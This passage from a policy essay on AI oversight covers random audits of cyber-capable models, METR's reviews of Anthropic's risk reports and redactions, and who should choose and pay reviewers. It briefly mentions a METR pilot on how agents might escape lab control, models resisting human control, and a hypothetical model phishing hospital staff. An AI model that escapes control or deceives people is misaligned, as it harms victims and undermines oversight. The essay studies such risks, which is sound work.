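Suppose 12 models stay below the threshold in a year, and the regulator then picks four at random to audit. In each audit, professional hackers attack realistic copies of company networks, and the regulator randomly chooses which hackers may use the model. If the test had missed three dangerous models, the audits would have a 75% chance of including at least one of them. If the test had missed only one, the chance would be 33%.

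Random audits therefore work less well here than in Schultzberg's simulation, where a company released many changes in each period. With so few models, a regulator might need to audit most of them. If each audit cost $1.9 million, as the biology trial did, auditing all 12 models would cost about $23 million a year. The largest developers could afford that, but a small one might not. These audits would measure break-ins to copied networks, so the regulator would still need reports of real attacks.

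The test expires after 12 months, or sooner if it stops separating the models, which can happen quickly. In March 2026, METR estimated the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete half the time. The estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A regulator with a threshold of 24 hours could not have told from that result whether the model exceeded it.

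The law also has to specify what happens if the test expires before the panel agrees on a new one. If the restrictions lapsed, developers would gain by dragging out the discussion. If they applied to every new model, developers would have a reason to help the panel finish, though a slow panel could then delay harmless products.

Finally, suppose that five months in, criminals break into 20 hospitals using a model that took over only five of the 60 simulated networks. The model wrote messages that tricked hospital staff into revealing their passwords, but the simulated networks had no staff to trick. The regulator withdraws the metric, publishes its reasons and restricts every model that passed on it until the panel has a better test. Developers can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The FDA took more than three years to rescind Amarin's agreement after the first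 disappointing trial, a delay that would outlast several generations of AI models. Withdrawing the metric would not stop people from using models they had already downloaded.

### What METR found at Anthropic

No developer goes through a review this demanding. The closest examples may be METR's reviews of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

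In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report, which had argued that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

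Besides reviewing the company's results, METR questioned whether the survey was a sensible measure at all and recommended other evidence that might give earlier warning.

Anthropic's next report, in August, also argued that the risk from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

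Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions. However, METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its own report, and they led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's third review, published on 5 November, again concerned automated research, but METR had far more access this time. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

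Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark analysis put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

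A pass mark anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9 would therefore have been open to dispute, and the company had already taken some advantage of that uncertainty. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

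In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have influenced the announcement, but the timing alone doesn't show that.

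### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to say where the redactions mattered, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", Brinsa reports. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

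Anthropic's reason is plausible. If a detail would help rivals build powerful models sooner, publishing it could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. But the same detail would be worth money to Anthropic, and readers can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction. A government official with access to both versions could check each redaction and restore any text whose removal protected only the company's reputation.

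A review can involve less redaction than this. METR also ran a pilot study of how AI agents might escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. But the pilot covered a different question, and the speed of a company's research may be a more valuable secret.

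Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a lenient one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that rival companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, which are usually too vague for them to copy the methods. She accepts that full transparency is impossible. METR's report on the break-in by OpenAI's agents, for example, described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

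### Who should choose and pay the reviewer?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Declining payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to do another assessment.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges says an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

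METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. But this doesn't answer the objection about authority, because a company that disliked such a review could choose not to invite METR back. Outsiders also can't see what a reviewer decided not to ask for.

Anthropic announced in October that it was giving METR "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. These rules are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and chose the evaluators, which include METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Under the White House accord, each of the six companies also hires its own auditor, and Stan lists no rule about how a company should choose one.

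A regulator could break this link by charging every large developer a levy and assigning reviewers by lot from a licensed list. A developer could object to a reviewer with a conflict of interest but could not pick the replacement. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, and a new team might spend much of that time learning how the company works. The regulator could therefore keep each reviewer with the same developer for two or three years before moving it to another.

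Government testing institutes are more independent of developers, because taxpayers fund them and no developer chooses them. But a public institute without a legal right to test a model depends on the developer's goodwill, as METR does. Public funding can also bring political pressure, as the White House's control over new members of FDA committees shows. A law could give institutes and private reviewers the same right to test models and publish their findings without the developer's approval, and could fine developers that refuse access.

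Developers may also help write the law that requires independent review. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill based on the FRONTIER Act, a proposal to make large developers hire licensed auditors. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than the Act in some ways and weaker in others, and objected to how much state law the draft would have overridden.

### Licensed verifiers or insurers

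Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Dean Ball, a policy writer, would leave most of the technical work to private organisations. In Hadfield's "regulatory markets", developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds accountable for safety. Ball compares his version to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. The argument for both is that private verifiers have expertise and can move quickly, and that competition would push them to improve their methods.

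Competition could also push verifiers to be lenient, because a verifier that failed too many models could lose its customers. AI Frontiers describes this conflict of interest.

Hadfield's answer depends on the government's ability to punish a bad verifier. This could work for common harms. If the chatbots approved by one verifier injured twice as many people per million conversations as those approved by another, the government could take away the first verifier's licence. But for a rare harm, such as an attack on a power grid, there may be no record to compare until after the disaster. A lenient verifier and a strict one would look equally good for years, and the lenient one would be cheaper. The comparison with banks also gives reason for doubt, because German supervisors had approved the models that underestimated the risk of default.

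The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to estimate that risk accurately. It could require tests before offering cover and charge more for a dangerous model. Developers could still look for a lenient insurer, but one that ignored risks to win customers would lose money when the claims arrived.

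This is a good incentive for harms that are frequent enough to price and that lead to successful claims. It is weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more money than it has. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The annual premium would have to be $50 million to cover the expected loss. But an insurer with only $5 billion would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the damage, so its own expected loss is $5 million, and it could charge far less than $50 million and still expect a profit. The government could require insurers to hold larger reserves or share the risk. It would still have to judge whether the one in 1,000 estimate was right, and insurers have no past claims to base it on.

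Insurance also can't help someone who was harmed but can't prove it. A man who took the wrong dose of a drug on a chatbot's advice might never find out what went wrong, and then nobody would compensate him. Insurers would need the same incident records as a regulator, and a public panel would still have to decide which harms the insurance covers. Compulsory insurance could replace the developer's choice of auditor, but not the rest of the procedure.

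### Expertise, security and delay

Skilled reviewers are scarce, but independent review may need fewer of them than it seems. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it four times a year at each of the accord's six companies would take about 14 full-time staff, fewer than the 36 in the evaluation unit of Europe's AI Office. But that estimate covers only one question, and a full review would cover many.

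The same few experts also work with both AI developers and public bodies. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also partners with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the AI Office, according to its home page. A mistake in METR's methods could therefore spread to reviews that look independent of one another. Paying for a second group to repeat some of its work would be a good use of a levy.

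Reviewers who hold secret tests and company data are also targets for thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that they got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A set of test networks would be useless as a held-out test once stolen, and details of an unreleased model could be worth far more. Reviewers could reduce the danger by examining the most sensitive material only on the developer's premises, as long as the developer couldn't watch which files they opened.

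Choosing the metric would cause most of the delay. The FDA's programme took 12 years to qualify bone density, and an AI panel that slow would be useless. The panel could have six months to adopt a provisional threshold, which the audits would then test. To run the test, the institute could attack all 60 networks at once in a day, and scorers might need another week. That wait would be a problem for a company that plans to release a model within days of finishing it, but the company could submit a nearly finished version first and have the institute repeat part of the test on the final one.

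Cotra has a more basic objection, that much of the current talk about auditing is premature because companies' claims about whether humans could lose control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure that risk. She would rather have outside investigators gather evidence and publish it. A panel can define a break-in to a computer network well enough to set a threshold for it, but a threshold set today for whether a model would resist human control would probably be a precise number for something nobody knows how to measure.
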